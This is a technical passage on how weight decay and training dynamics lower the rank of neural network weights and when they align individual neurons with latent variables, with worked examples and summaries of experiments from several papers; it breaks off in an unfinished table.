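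In the two-layer linear network, a direction with zero weight is also a resting point, even when its singular value is above λ. Kobayashi and colleagues show that this resting point is unstable if the hidden layer is wide enough, so a small disturbance lets the weight grow. They checked the result by training two 5-by-5 matrices to match a diagonal target with entries from 0.2 to 1. As they raised λ, the singular values of the product fell linearly and reached zero in order from smallest to largest.

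*Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) derives the same equivalence as part of a wider theory of how representations change during training. It also plots the effective rank of the learned representation against the strength of weight decay, and describes the drop in rank as a phase transition. Soft thresholding is a simple explanation for sudden drops, since each direction disappears at its own value of λ.

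### What depth adds

A linear network can have L layers instead of two. In a chain with one neuron per layer and product s, the sum of squared weights is smallest when every weight is s^(1/L), which gives a total of L·s^(2/L). For matrices, the smallest total squared norm is

L(s₁^(2/L) + … + sᵣ^(2/L)),

a formula that Dai, Karzand and Srebro derived in 2021. With L = 2 it gives twice the nuclear norm, as before. The next table shows the cost per layer of each direction of diag(4, 1, 0.3).

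| Layers | s = 4 | s = 1 | s = 0.3 | Total per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 3.55 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1 | 0.79 | 3.11 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.98 | 3.00 |

As depth grows, the total per layer approaches 3, the rank of the matrix. Every nonzero singular value then adds about the same amount to the penalty, so shrinking a direction in a deep network reduces the penalty much less than removing it. With four layers and the same λ of 0.5, the best singular values for the example are about 3.74, 0 and 0. The strongest direction shrinks less than it did with two layers, and the middle one, which was kept with two layers, is removed.

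In a chain of L weights of size ε, the product is ε^L, while the L2 penalty scales as ε². With three or more layers, the reduction in error is therefore much smaller than the penalty when ε is small. Setting all the weights to zero is then a local minimum for any positive λ, and a deep network that starts too close to zero can stay there.

### A rank for nonlinear functions

ReLU networks compute piecewise-linear functions, which have flat pieces joined at creases. The usual definition of rank does not apply to these functions, so Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, uses two replacements. The Jacobian rank is the largest rank, over all inputs, of the function's Jacobian, which is the matrix of its slopes at a point. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which one piecewise-linear function can compress the input to k numbers and another can compute the function's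 output from them.

The bottleneck rank is never smaller than the Jacobian rank, but it can be larger. For example, a function that returns every point on a circle unchanged has Jacobian rank 1, because the circle is one-dimensional. Its bottleneck rank is 2, because any continuous code that uses a single number must give two different points on the circle the same value.

Jacot defines the representation cost of a function as the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of depth L can compute it. He proves that, as L goes to infinity, the limit of this cost divided by L lies between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank. The upper bound comes from constructing a network whose first few layers compress the input to k numbers, where k is the bottleneck rank, and whose last few layers compute the output from them. The layers in between copy the k numbers forward. Each copying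 layer needs k weights of 1, so it adds k to the sum, and in a deep network these layers contribute nearly all of the total. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank, and it does for any function that is linear apart from an invertible distortion of its inputs and outputs.

This is the closest nonlinear counterpart to recovering the dimension. If k latent variables generate the data through an invertible piecewise-linear function, k is the smallest bottleneck rank of an autoencoder that reproduces the data perfectly. An autoencoder that reaches this rank also removes noise, because it maps points near the data back onto the k-dimensional surface where the data lie. Jacot trained a deep and a shallow autoencoder on points along a curve in the plane, and only the deep one moved random points onto the curve.

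### When the penalty recovers the true rank

In a linear network, a rank that is too low shows up as error on the training data. This need not happen in a nonlinear network, because a function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set. It can map the inputs to distinct positions on a line, then bend the line so that it passes through every target. Jacot proves that when the network is deep enough, the global minimum of the penalised loss is approximately such a function, even if the data came from several latent variables.

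The L2 penalty for this solution grows with the number of examples N. The line has to pass through every target, and if the targets fill a k-dimensional region, its length and therefore its slopes must grow with N. The penalty per layer for a rank-1 fit is at least a constant times N^((2/L)(1 − 1/k)). For k = 2, going from a thousand to a million examples doubles this lower bound with 10 layers but raises it by only 7% with 100 layers. The penalty per layer for the true function is at most k + C/L, where C does not depend on N. There should therefore be a middle range of depths in which the true rank has the lowest penalty, and this range widens as N grows. Shallower networks may overestimate the rank, and deeper ones may underestimate it.

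Jacot tested this with a 13-layer network that was 100 neurons wide and 500 examples from a function of rank 4 with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. After training with an L2 penalty, the hidden representations in the middle layers had about four dimensions. The sum of squared weights was about 6 per layer, well above the limiting value of 4, so the infinite-depth theory was only roughly accurate at this depth.

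The finite-depth theory explains part of the gap. A follow-up paper, *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023), expands the representation cost as the depth L times a rank, plus a term that does not grow with L, plus smaller corrections. The second term measures how irregular the function is. It is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values, at points where the Jacobian has full rank for that function. A penalised network therefore balances using few dimensions against mapping smoothly into and out of them, and extra depth puts more weight on using few dimensions.

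Jacot trained networks of different depths on a synthetic task with a true rank of 2. The rank of the middle weight matrix, counted as the number of singular values above 0.1, fell in steps as depth increased. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and the weights went to zero. The learned rank was often too high, but Jacot never saw gradient descent reach a solution that fitted the data with too low a rank, although his theorem proves that such solutions exist. He suggests that these solutions incur too large an L2 penalty when there is plenty of data, and that they lie in narrow minima where gradient descent is unstable. Neither explanation is complete, and nobody has yet proved why training avoids ranks between 1 and the true one.

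The 2023 paper also proves that the copying structure appears in any network whose weights are nearly as small as possible, so training does not have to find the global minimum. Suppose the true rank is 2, the squared weights of an L-layer network sum to 2L + 5, and the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values is 1 at some input. In a 100-layer network, at least 90 of the weight matrices must lie within a squared distance of 0.5 from a matrix with two singular values of 1 and the rest 0. With 1,000 layers, at least 900 must lie within 0.05.

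Low-rank weights do not guarantee low-dimensional activity, because a small leftover weight can still matter if the activations it multiplies are huge. Jacot gives an example of a simple function whose minimum-norm representations grow without limit as the depth L increases. To exclude such cases, he assumes that the network's outputs do not become too sensitive to small changes in its weights. A learning rate that shrinks no faster than 1/L ensures this, since over-sensitive solutions are unstable at that rate. Under this condition, nearly all hidden layers have about k dimensions, and activity in any further direction shrinks roughly as 1/√L. In this theory, the dimension of the hidden representation therefore depends on both the penalty and the optimiser.

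### Attention layers under weight decay

Few practical networks are 100-layer stacks of plain ReLU layers, but transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain pairs of matrices that multiply each other directly. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), with one vector per token. Its attention heads move information between tokens. Each head multiplies one token's vector by a query matrix W_Q and another's by a key matrix W_K, and the inner product of the results determines how much information the head moves from the second token to the first. This inner product depends on the two matrices only through W_KᵀW_Q. Similarly, the information moved depends on the head's output matrix P and value matrix W_V only through their product PW_V.

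Kobayashi and colleagues therefore expected weight decay to lower the rank of both products. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of the sum of all of them. For diag(4, 1, 0.3), all three are needed, so the measure is 1. For the soft-thresholded values 3.5, 0.5 and 0, two are enough, so the measure is 0.67.

They trained three kinds of transformer with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The first was a two-layer model that had to recall which token had been paired with which in a list of 20 pairs. The second was a language model with 125 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a standard text collection. The third was an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each model, they varied the decay on the attention weights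 and held it fixed on all other weights. Stronger decay lowered the rank of both products in all three models. In the language model and the image classifier, a decay of 0.1, the value reported for GPT-3 and Llama 2, gave a noticeably lower rank than no decay.

The effect on the language model's performance was small. The table shows the model's perplexity on test text for some of the settings tested. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The feed-forward layers are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately.

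| Decay on feed-forward weights | No decay on attention | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

An attention decay of 0.1 gave the best perplexity in every row, so some loss of rank did no harm and may have helped. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that low rank in attention can damage language models, but at these settings even the strongest attention decay left perplexity close to what it was without any. Decay on the feed-forward weights affected perplexity more.

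They also examined two trained models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a published image transformer. In both, the query and key matrices had nearly equal norms, as did the value and output matrices, and the nuclear norm of each product was almost equal to the L2 penalty on its factors. This agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence than the training runs, because wide random matrices of the same size are nearly balanced before training. Gradient descent in very small steps preserves that balance even without a penalty. Measuring how much weight decay reduced Llama 2's rank would require comparing it with a Llama 2 trained without weight decay.

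Most weight matrices in a transformer are not part of such a pair, and the one-matrix calculation suggests that ordinary weight decay should reduce their rank less. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) replaces the squared norm with the nuclear norm of each weight matrix, so that every update subtracts from the singular values. In LLaMA-style language models with 124 million to 500 million parameters, this made the weights easier to compress to low rank than standard weight decay did, at the same validation loss. This suggests that standard decay leaves a good deal of rank that a model doesn't need. But the paper's aim was smaller and faster models, and easier compression does not imply that the remaining directions are easier to interpret.

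### Clustered features

A classifier's weight matrices can also become low-rank because many examples become alike. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, 2024) links the two through the gradient. For a single example, the gradient of the data loss with respect to a weight matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so its rank is at most 1. If all the examples are represented by only K distinct vectors at some layer, each with its own label, then the gradients of all later matrices have rank at most K. When training with an L2 penalty stops changing the weights, the penalty's gradient for each matrix, which is a multiple of the matrix itself, exactly cancels the data gradient. Each of these later matrices therefore also has rank at most K.

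Real features only approximate K distinct vectors. Zangrando and colleagues measure the spread with the total cluster variation, the smallest average squared distance from the examples to their cluster centres when K clusters are allowed. They prove that a weight matrix at such a resting point lies within a distance of

(constant/λ) × (total cluster variation of an earlier layer)

from some matrix of rank K. The constant depends on how sharply the gradients curve within the region the features occupy, so it can vary with the trained network and with λ. The bound is useful when features cluster tightly, but says little when the penalty is very weak.

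An experiment tested the relation by training four-layer networks on data from ten overlapping clouds of points, with different cloud widths and penalty strengths. All the weight matrices had a rank of essentially 10 when the clouds were narrow enough, and their ranks moved closer to 10 as the penalty increased.

The bound assumes the clustering. In a second theorem, Zangrando and colleagues prove that total collapse, with one vector per class in every hidden layer, has the lowest weight norm among networks that fit the labels. This result holds only under strict conditions. The first layer must have no penalty and as many neurons as there are training examples, and the activation functions after it must be invertible, which excludes ReLU. The theorem also limits the singular values and excludes layers whose rank is below the number of classes. They acknowledge that solutions of lower rank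 can be optimal in some settings. They also prove that, if all the layers are equally wide, almost every perfect fit is connected to a collapsed one by a path along which the training objective falls, but SGD may not follow that path.

In their experiments on 200 MNIST images, ten-layer networks reached almost zero cluster variation in all 100 runs, with ranks close to 10. They chose the widths and the penalty to match the theorem, so the experiments test the theory more than they show what happens in normal practice. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the known links between weight decay and rank minimisation as results for idealised settings.

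Collapse also means that the rank in a digit classifier reflects the ten classes rather than the number of latent variables that produced the images. A digit's slant and stroke thickness are real latent variables, but every image of a 7 has the same representation in the collapsed layer, so no probe could recover them from it. When the targets are continuous, such as the position of a disc, the examples do not fall into a few clusters, and the bound gives no reason to expect a low rank.

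### What low rank leaves unreadable

Even when the rank equals the number of latent variables, the hidden representation can be a nonlinear function of them. Suppose the variables are a and b, and a deep ReLU network carries the two numbers a and b + |a| through its middle layers. The second number is 4 both when a = 3 and b = 1 and when a = 0 and b = 4. The last layers can recover b by subtracting |a|, but no linear probe can read b from a middle layer over the full range of a, even though the layer has two dimensions. Adding and later subtracting |a| increases the weight norm by an amount that does not grow with depth, so the leading term in Jacot's cost is the same as if the network carried a and b directly.

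One of Jacot's experiments produced a two-dimensional representation with this kind of ambiguity. He trained a 25-layer network with an L2 penalty to predict how the loss would fall as gradient descent fitted a vector v to a fixed direction w. Apart from a little noise, the answer depends only on the squared length of v along w and its squared distance from that axis. The hidden representation had the right dimension, since the middle weight matrices had two large singular values and starting points that differed only by a rotation around w were represented in nearly the same way. But the two hidden coordinates matched the two known quantities only up to an invertible transformation. Jacot recognised them by checking that the paths of different gradient descent runs did not cross in the plane, which required knowing how the task worked.

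A linear network does not bend the latent variables, but its hidden layer can still rotate them freely. In a layer of 100 neurons, a rotation can spread the two variables that remain after soft thresholding over every neuron without increasing the penalized loss.

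## When individual neurons line up with latent variables

An L2 penalty has no effect on which neuron carries which variable. For example, in the minimum-norm network for the map diag(4, 1), both weight matrices are diag(2, 1), so each neuron carries one input. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees replaces W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Qᵀ, where Q is the rotation matrix. This changes neither the map nor the penalty, but each neuron now carries a mix of both inputs.

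| | Aligned network | Rotated network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W₁ | [[2, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1.41, −0.71], [1.41, 0.71]] |
| W₂ | [[2, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1.41, 1.41], [−0.71, 0.71]] |
| h for input (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| h for input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| W₂W₁ | diag(4, 1) | diag(4, 1) |
| ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | 10 | 10 |

Both neurons in the rotated network respond to both inputs, at the same total cost. This holds for any rotation, because QᵀQ is the identity:

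‖QW₁‖² = tr(W₁ᵀQᵀQW₁) = tr(W₁ᵀW₁) = ‖W₁‖².

The same calculation applies to W₂Qᵀ. Training with plain SGD doesn't break the tie either. Rotating the hidden layer rotates the gradient of the data loss in the same way, and weight decay only multiplies the weights by a number. Two runs that start a rotation apart and see the same batches therefore stay that rotation apart throughout training. The final axes come from the random starting weights, and the usual Gaussian starting weights have no preferred orientation. With two hidden neurons and two variables, the chance of ending within 5 degrees of an aligned network is one in nine. (Adam adjusts each weight separately, so this argument does not cover it.)

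### Unequal penalties on different neurons

In a linear autoencoder with k hidden neurons, the encoder is W₁ and the decoder is W₂. The best reconstruction uses the k directions along which the data vary most, called the principal directions. Without a penalty, training finds the subspace that these directions span but not the directions themselves, because any invertible mixture of the k neurons reconstructs the data equally well. An earlier paper had reported reading the principal directions off a trained decoder, which should have been impossible without a penalty, but its code turned out to use an L2 penalty. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) started from this result in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*.

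Kunin and colleagues proved that with the penalty λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), the encoder is the transpose of the decoder wherever the gradient is zero. When the data vary enough in all k directions, the best decoder is

W₂ = UDOᵀ.

The columns of U are the principal directions, O is an arbitrary rotation, and D is diagonal with entries √(1 − λ/σᵢ²), where σᵢ² is the total squared variation of the data along direction i. If σ₁² = 100, σ₂² = 20 and λ = 10, the entries of D are 0.95 and 0.71. Because a uniform penalty makes these entries differ, an SVD of the decoder recovers each principal direction up to its sign. But the penalty leaves the rotation O free, so a single neuron still carries an arbitrary mixture of the principal directions.

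In autoencoders with nine hidden neurons trained on MNIST, the decoder's singular vectors matched the principal directions with this penalty, but not with a penalty on ‖W₂W₁‖² or with no penalty.

Giving each hidden neuron its own penalty strength removes the remaining freedom. In the diag(2, 1) network, the squared incoming and outgoing weights sum to 8 for the first neuron and 2 for the second. With strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.1 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. After the 45-degree rotation, each neuron's squared weights sum to 5, and the penalty is 1.5. After a 90-degree rotation, which swaps the neurons, it is 1.8. For a rotation by θ, the penalty is 1.2 + 0.6 sin²θ, so the aligned network has the lowest penalty.

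Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, proved the general result for linear autoencoders. If the principal directions have different variances and every penalty strength is small enough, each neuron represents one principal direction at the global minimum. The weaker a neuron's penalty, the more variance its direction has. Under these conditions, every local minimum is a global minimum.

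The "eventually" in the title refers to how slow training is. Gradient descent quickly finds the right subspace, then turns towards the right axes very slowly, because the loss hardly changes with the angle. On MNIST with 20 hidden neurons, the uniform penalty failed to align the neurons, as the theory predicts, and the unequal penalties aligned them slowly. On synthetic data with 1,000 input dimensions, autoencoders with unequal penalties and large hidden layers did not reach even rough alignment within 50,000 epochs. Adam helped but didn't solve the problem. The reconstruction error is almost no help in detecting the misalignment, since it is already low when the turning starts. Bao and colleagues designed an update that rotates the hidden layer explicitly, and it aligned the neurons much faster.

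Neurons that align perfectly with the principal directions may still not match the latent variables. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent latent variables with equal variance, and the network's two inputs are z₁ + 0.6z₂ and 0.8z₂. The first principal component is then proportional to z₁ + z₂ and the second to z₂ − z₁, so each neuron of an aligned autoencoder would mix the two variables with weights of equal size.

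### Weight decay as a penalty on whole ReLU neurons

In a ReLU network with one output, each hidden neuron contributes a·max(0, w·x), where w is its vector of incoming weights and a is its outgoing weight. The bound used earlier for a neuron with one input also holds here:

½(a² + ‖w‖²) ≥ |a|‖w‖.

The two sides are equal when |a| = ‖w‖, and rescaling a ReLU neuron can always make this true without changing the neuron's contribution. The network's minimum L2 penalty is therefore λ times the sum of |a|‖w‖ over the neurons. Rescaling every w to length one turns this expression into λ times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights.

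A penalty on absolute values can set a weight to exactly zero, for the same reason that soft thresholding removes a small singular value. With several outputs, the sum contains ‖a‖‖w‖, where a is now a vector, so the penalty removes a neuron's connections to all outputs together. The penalty does not always minimise the number of neurons, since the one-neuron and two-neuron networks that fit the targets 0, 0, 1 and 3 had the same weight norm.

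The inequality also holds for linear neurons, but it does not favour any axes there. The sum of ‖a‖‖w‖ is 4 + 1 = 5 for the aligned diag(2, 1) network and 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 for the rotated one. ReLU makes a difference because it can remove negative values that a rotated neuron needs to pass on. In a network without biases, two aligned neurons can reproduce two non-negative variables, x₁ and x₂, with squared weights that sum to 4. After a 45-degree rotation, one neuron carries (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which is never negative, and the other carries (x₂ − x₁)/√2, which ReLU sets to zero whenever x₁ is larger. The network then needs a third neuron for (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which raises the sum of squared weights to 6.

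If the data cover every combination of non-negative values, every network whose squared weights total 4 has one variable per neuron. On any region where the same neurons are active, the matrices awᵀ of those neurons must add up to the identity. The identity has nuclear norm 2, so ‖a‖‖w‖ must sum to at least 2 over the active neurons. Because the squared weights total 4, the sum over all the neurons is at most 2. It is therefore exactly 2, every neuron must be active everywhere, and no incoming weight can be negative. A sum of exactly 2 also requires each neuron's a to point in the same direction as its w. The off-diagonal entries of the awᵀ matrices are then non-negative and must add up to zero, so each neuron has a single nonzero incoming weight.

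This argument fails if the data are bounded and the network has unpenalized biases. Adding a large enough bias to (x₂ − x₁)/√2 keeps it positive for every input, and the output layer can then subtract the bias. Two mixed neurons are then enough, and their squared weights sum to 4.

The alignment also depends on the target function. If the output is max(0, x₁ + x₂), a network can minimize the weight-norm penalty with one neuron, which adds the two variables. This neuron represents the sum, which determines the output, but not either variable separately.

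### Non-negative activity with an energy cost

A large bias keeps a neuron that mixes latent variables positive by making it more active, so a penalty on activity discourages mixing. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, studied this as a model of the brain, where firing rates cannot be negative and firing uses energy. They proved that, among non-negative linear representations of independent latent variables with a fixed total variance, those with the lowest mean squared activity have at most one variable per neuron.

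For example, let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A neuron aligned with one of them needs a bias of 1 to stay non-negative. Its mean squared activity is the variance plus the squared bias, 1/3 + 1, so two aligned neurons have a total of 2.67. A 45-degree rotation leaves the variances at 1/3. But (s₁ + s₂)/√2 can be as low as −√2, so each mixed neuron needs a bias of √2. Its mean squared activity is then 1/3 + 2, and the total for two neurons rises to 4.67.

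Independence is a stronger condition than necessary. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found the exact condition, for any dataset, under which individual neurons align with latent variables in linear autoencoders that reconstruct those variables perfectly. Their objective combines the mean squared activity with an L2 penalty on the weights. If the vectors that encode the variables have fixed lengths, the weight penalty is smallest whenever these vectors are perpendicular. Rotating them all together keeps them perpendicular, so only the activity term can favour aligned neurons. The strength of the weight penalty therefore does not appear in the final condition.

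The condition compares squared biases. For two uncorrelated variables s₁ and s₂ with mean zero and minimum −1, separate neurons have squared biases that sum to 2, while a neuron for s₁ + s₂ needs a bias of −min(s₁ + s₂). If some data point has both variables at their minimum, that bias is 2 and its square is 4, so separate neurons give the lower total. If s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1.3, the squared bias is at most 1.69, so mixing gives the lower total. The full theorem extends this comparison to every weighting of the variables, with a correction for correlations. Separate neurons are optimal only if they give the lower total in every case.

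Whether latent variables get separate neurons therefore depends more on the extremes of the data than on whether the variables are independent. Two correlated variables still get separate neurons if all four corners of their joint range occur in the data, and removing a single data point can change the optimum. In the disc images, a large disc at the edge would be cut off, so a dataset of whole discs lacks some combinations of extreme size and position, and the two could end up mixed in the same neurons.

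Dorrell and colleagues tested this in nonlinear networks, including one that received images with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. The hidden layer used ReLU, with penalties on both activity and weights. With these constraints, each neuron specialised in one of the two quantities when they were independent. Neurons did not specialise when the researchers removed the constraints. Leaving out corner combinations, where both quantities take extreme values, made the neurons respond to a mix of the two. Correlations that kept the corners caused less mixing, even when the statistical dependence was equally strong.

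They also trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. To an observer who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of those two. A neuron that looks mixed may therefore encode a single variable that the interpreter has not considered.

In the linear networks of the earlier sections, the similarity matrix did not determine the axes at all. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and Latham (2026) prove that for a family of coding problems that includes some nonlinear networks, the optimal similarity matrix uniquely determines the neurons' response patterns if those patterns are different enough. They regard this as a partial justification for studying neurons one at a time.

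### Linear recovery in classifiers

The energy theorems assume that the hidden activity is a linear function of the latent variables. Zhou and Klindt (2026) derive this from a classifier's training objective in *Complete or Sparse*. In their set-up, an unknown invertible function g turns n latent variables z into an input x. The true class probabilities are the softmax of the scores W\*z, so each probability is proportional to the exponential of its class's score. The network can use any continuous encoder with m outputs, followed by a linear readout U and another softmax. Let h(z) be the encoder's output for the input generated from z, and let n′ be the rank of W\* after subtracting its average row from every row, which is the number of independent latent directions that affect the labels.

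If m is at least n′, every global minimum of the cross-entropy loss has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\*.

The readout sends ν(z) to zero, so ν(z) has no effect on the predictions. The proof relies on the best network matching the true probabilities exactly, which is possible with enough neurons. The log ratio of two class probabilities is the difference between the two classes' scores. In the true model, this difference is linear in z for every pair of classes, so it must also be linear in z in the network. The part of h that the readout uses is therefore linear in z, even though the inputs were a nonlinear function of z. The matrix A has rank n′, so if the labels depend on fewer directions than there are latent variables, no probe on this part of h can recover all the latent variables.

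The theorem applies only when the match is exact. Nielsen and colleagues constructed two classifiers with almost the same probabilities but unrelated embeddings, so a nearly perfect match guarantees much less.

When m is smaller than n′, a linear encoder maps at least one relevant latent direction to zero, so its predictions stay the same along that direction while the true probabilities change. A nonlinear encoder can reduce the loss by adjusting its output in a small region. Zhou and Klindt use this to prove that, apart from special cases, the best encoder is nonlinear. They tested the threshold with n′ = 8 and between 2 and 10 neurons. With fewer than 8 neurons, a nonlinear encoder matched the true probabilities better than a linear one for all three distributions of latent variables they tried. With 8 or 10, both matched them almost perfectly.

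### The theorem for one latent variable per neuron

Linear recovery still allows A to be any matrix of the right rank. To reduce it to one latent variable per neuron, Zhou and Klindt add several assumptions. The full list is:

- The inputs are a continuous, invertible function of the latent variables, the encoder is continuous, the readout is linear, and training reaches a global minimum of the expected loss.
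- The number of neurons, the number of latent variables and the rank n′ are all equal, which requires more classes than latent variables.
- The latent variables and the activations are never negative.
- Within each class, the latent variables are independent and follow exponential distributions, so values near zero are the most common.
- All classes are equally frequent, and the product of the exponential rates is the same for every class. This gives every class the same entropy.
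- The total variance of the activations within classes is fixed.
- Among the global minima with that variance, training selects one with the smallest mean squared activation.

When there are as many neurons as relevant directions, no dimensions are left for ν, so h(z) = Az and A is invertible. Activations cannot be negative for any non-negative z, so A has no negative entries. The mean squared activation is the variance plus the squared mean. If z₁ and z₂ are exponential with mean 1, a neuron that carries z₁ has variance 1 and mean 1, so its mean square is 2. A neuron that carries (z₁ + z₂)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean is √2, so its mean square is 3. Since A has no negative entries, mixing latent variables can only increase the mean squared activation. At the minimum, each neuron is therefore one latent variable times a positive constant.

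The theorem allows any values of these constants that give the right total variance. It recovers the axes but not the geometry, so the activations could be as badly stretched as those in the first section's stretched disc network.

The theorem's penalty applies to activations, not weights. Zhou and Klindt mention weight decay as one way to satisfy the energy assumption, but do not prove that it does. The theorem also assumes that the activations have fixed variance. Without this assumption, a network could shrink its activations towards zero and enlarge the readout weights to compensate.

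### What weight decay did in the experiments

Zhou and Klindt varied weight decay in their supplementary experiments. They trained classifiers with 5 latent variables, 5 ReLU neurons in the encoder's output layer and 100 classes. At each weight-decay strength, they trained networks from the same ten random starting points for a million updates. To measure alignment, they matched each latent variable to a different neuron and averaged the correlations. A score of 1 means every neuron is a scaled copy of one latent variable.

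| Weight decay | Runs that reached 0.90 | Median final score | Median updates to reach 0.90, successful runs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

This is direct evidence that weight decay can help to align neurons with latent variables, but the reason is unclear. Smaller weights may have reduced the activations, as the theorem requires, or the ReLU sparsity effect may have contributed. Neither explains a follow-up test in which a linear output layer replaced the ReLU. With a weight decay of 0.03, this network still scored 0.968, against 0.994 for the ReLU version. An L2 penalty alone cannot have aligned it, because rotating the encoder's output layer and counter-rotating the readout leaves every weight norm unchanged. The optimiser is a plausible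 cause, since the networks used Adam or its weight-decay variant AdamW, whose updates depend on the choice of axes. But Adam alone was not enough, as neurons in linear output layers still mixed the latent variables when the researchers trained them with Adam and no weight decay. The researchers did not report a comparison with plain SGD.

Other follow-up tests relaxed the theorem's assumptions, with weight decay kept at 0.03. Moderate correlation between the latent variables within a class lowered the score only to 0.968. Replacing the exponential distribution with a Gamma or Weibull distribution of the same mean gave scores of 0.990 and 0.984, respectively, but a log-normal distribution gave 0.668. Large differences in entropy between classes lowered the score to 0.662, and adding a bias to the readout raised it to 0.962.

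Giving the latent variables random signs had the largest effect. The score fell to 0.770 when each sign flipped with probability 0.1, and to 0.049 with probability 0.5. The neurons may still have tracked individual variables despite the low score. When the signs are random, the class probabilities depend only on the size of each latent variable, and a neuron that tracked one variable's size perfectly would have almost no correlation with that variable's signed value.

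These are small synthetic problems in which the researchers knew the latent variables. For real systems, they used an indirect test. They reasoned that if neurons align with true latent variables, the most interpretable neurons in one network should have close counterparts in another. They found this pattern in all twelve comparisons between four image models, and more weakly in three small language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant. The pattern is consistent with shared latent variables but does not show whether weight decay produced it.

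### Aligned axes and linearly decodable ones

The follow-up runs without weight decay had an average alignment score of 0.829, but a linear regression recovered the latent variables almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.999. An interpreter can therefore check for a known variable, such as the size of a disc, without aligned neurons, as long as the variable is linearly decodable and noise does not obscure it. Linear decodability also allows edits, because an interpreter who knows the directions of all the variables can change one and leave the others as they are.

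An interpreter who doesn't know which variables to look for needs more than linear decodability, because the variables can be decoded equally well from any rotation of the hidden layer. If individual neurons line up with the variables, the interpreter can look at the inputs that activate each neuron and try to name what they have in common. Otherwise, the interpreter needs some other property of the variables to identify the right directions. Zhou and Klindt prove that sparsity can be enough, even when there are more latent variables than neurons (superposition). If only a few variables are active at a time, and the labels depend on them in a way that distinguishes every such combination, searching for the sparsest explanation of the hidden activity recovers the variables.

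They tested this with 16 latent variables and 8 neurons. When the directions were known, the sparse search recovered the variables almost perfectly, whereas ordinary linear regression recovered about half of their variance. When an algorithm had to learn the directions from the hidden activity alone, the alignment score was about 0.86 with one variable active at a time and fell as more became active. They trained these networks without weight decay.

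## Gradient descent from small initial weights

Training can favour small weights even when the loss contains no weight penalty. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent in very small steps preserves any imbalance between the layers. A network that starts near zero has almost no imbalance, so it ends close to a minimum weight-norm solution, provided the training data determine the whole linear map.

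### A quantity that training conserves

Gradient flow is gradient descent on the full dataset in infinitely small steps, so it has no gradient noise. Let G be the gradient of the data loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. By the chain rule, the layers change at the rates

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ.

The product rule then gives

d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt = −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ − W₁GᵀW₂,

d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt = −W₁GᵀW₂ − W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ.

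The two right-hand sides are identical, so W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ never changes. With an ordinary learning rate η, each step changes this difference by an amount proportional to η², so it stays only approximately constant.

If all the weights start near zero, the difference between W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ starts near zero and stays there. The trained layers then nearly satisfy the balance condition for minimum weight-norm solutions, W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, so their total squared norm is close to the smallest possible for the map they compute.

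The network must also learn the right map. If every training example has a complete target, a perfect fit determines the map on all observed input directions. The weights on unobserved directions receive no gradient, so they keep their tiny initial values. Training therefore ends near the form that Braun and colleagues derived, W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ. The axes are still arbitrary because R depends on the random initialization.

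"Near zero" refers to the norm of the layer as a whole. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with weights of size 0.01 has a squared norm of 100, whereas two layers can represent the map diag(4, 1) with a total squared norm of only 10.

Kobayashi and colleagues showed that an L2 penalty of (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) makes the difference between W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ decay as e^(−2λt). The penalty therefore brings the layers into balance whatever the initial weights.

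In the chain with one hidden neuron, which has to reach w₂w₁ = 1, the conserved quantity is w₁² − w₂². The final sum of squares follows from the identity

(w₁² + w₂²)² = (w₁² − w₂²)² + 4(w₁w₂)².

| Start (w₁, w₂) | w₁² − w₂² throughout | End (w₁, w₂) | Final sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
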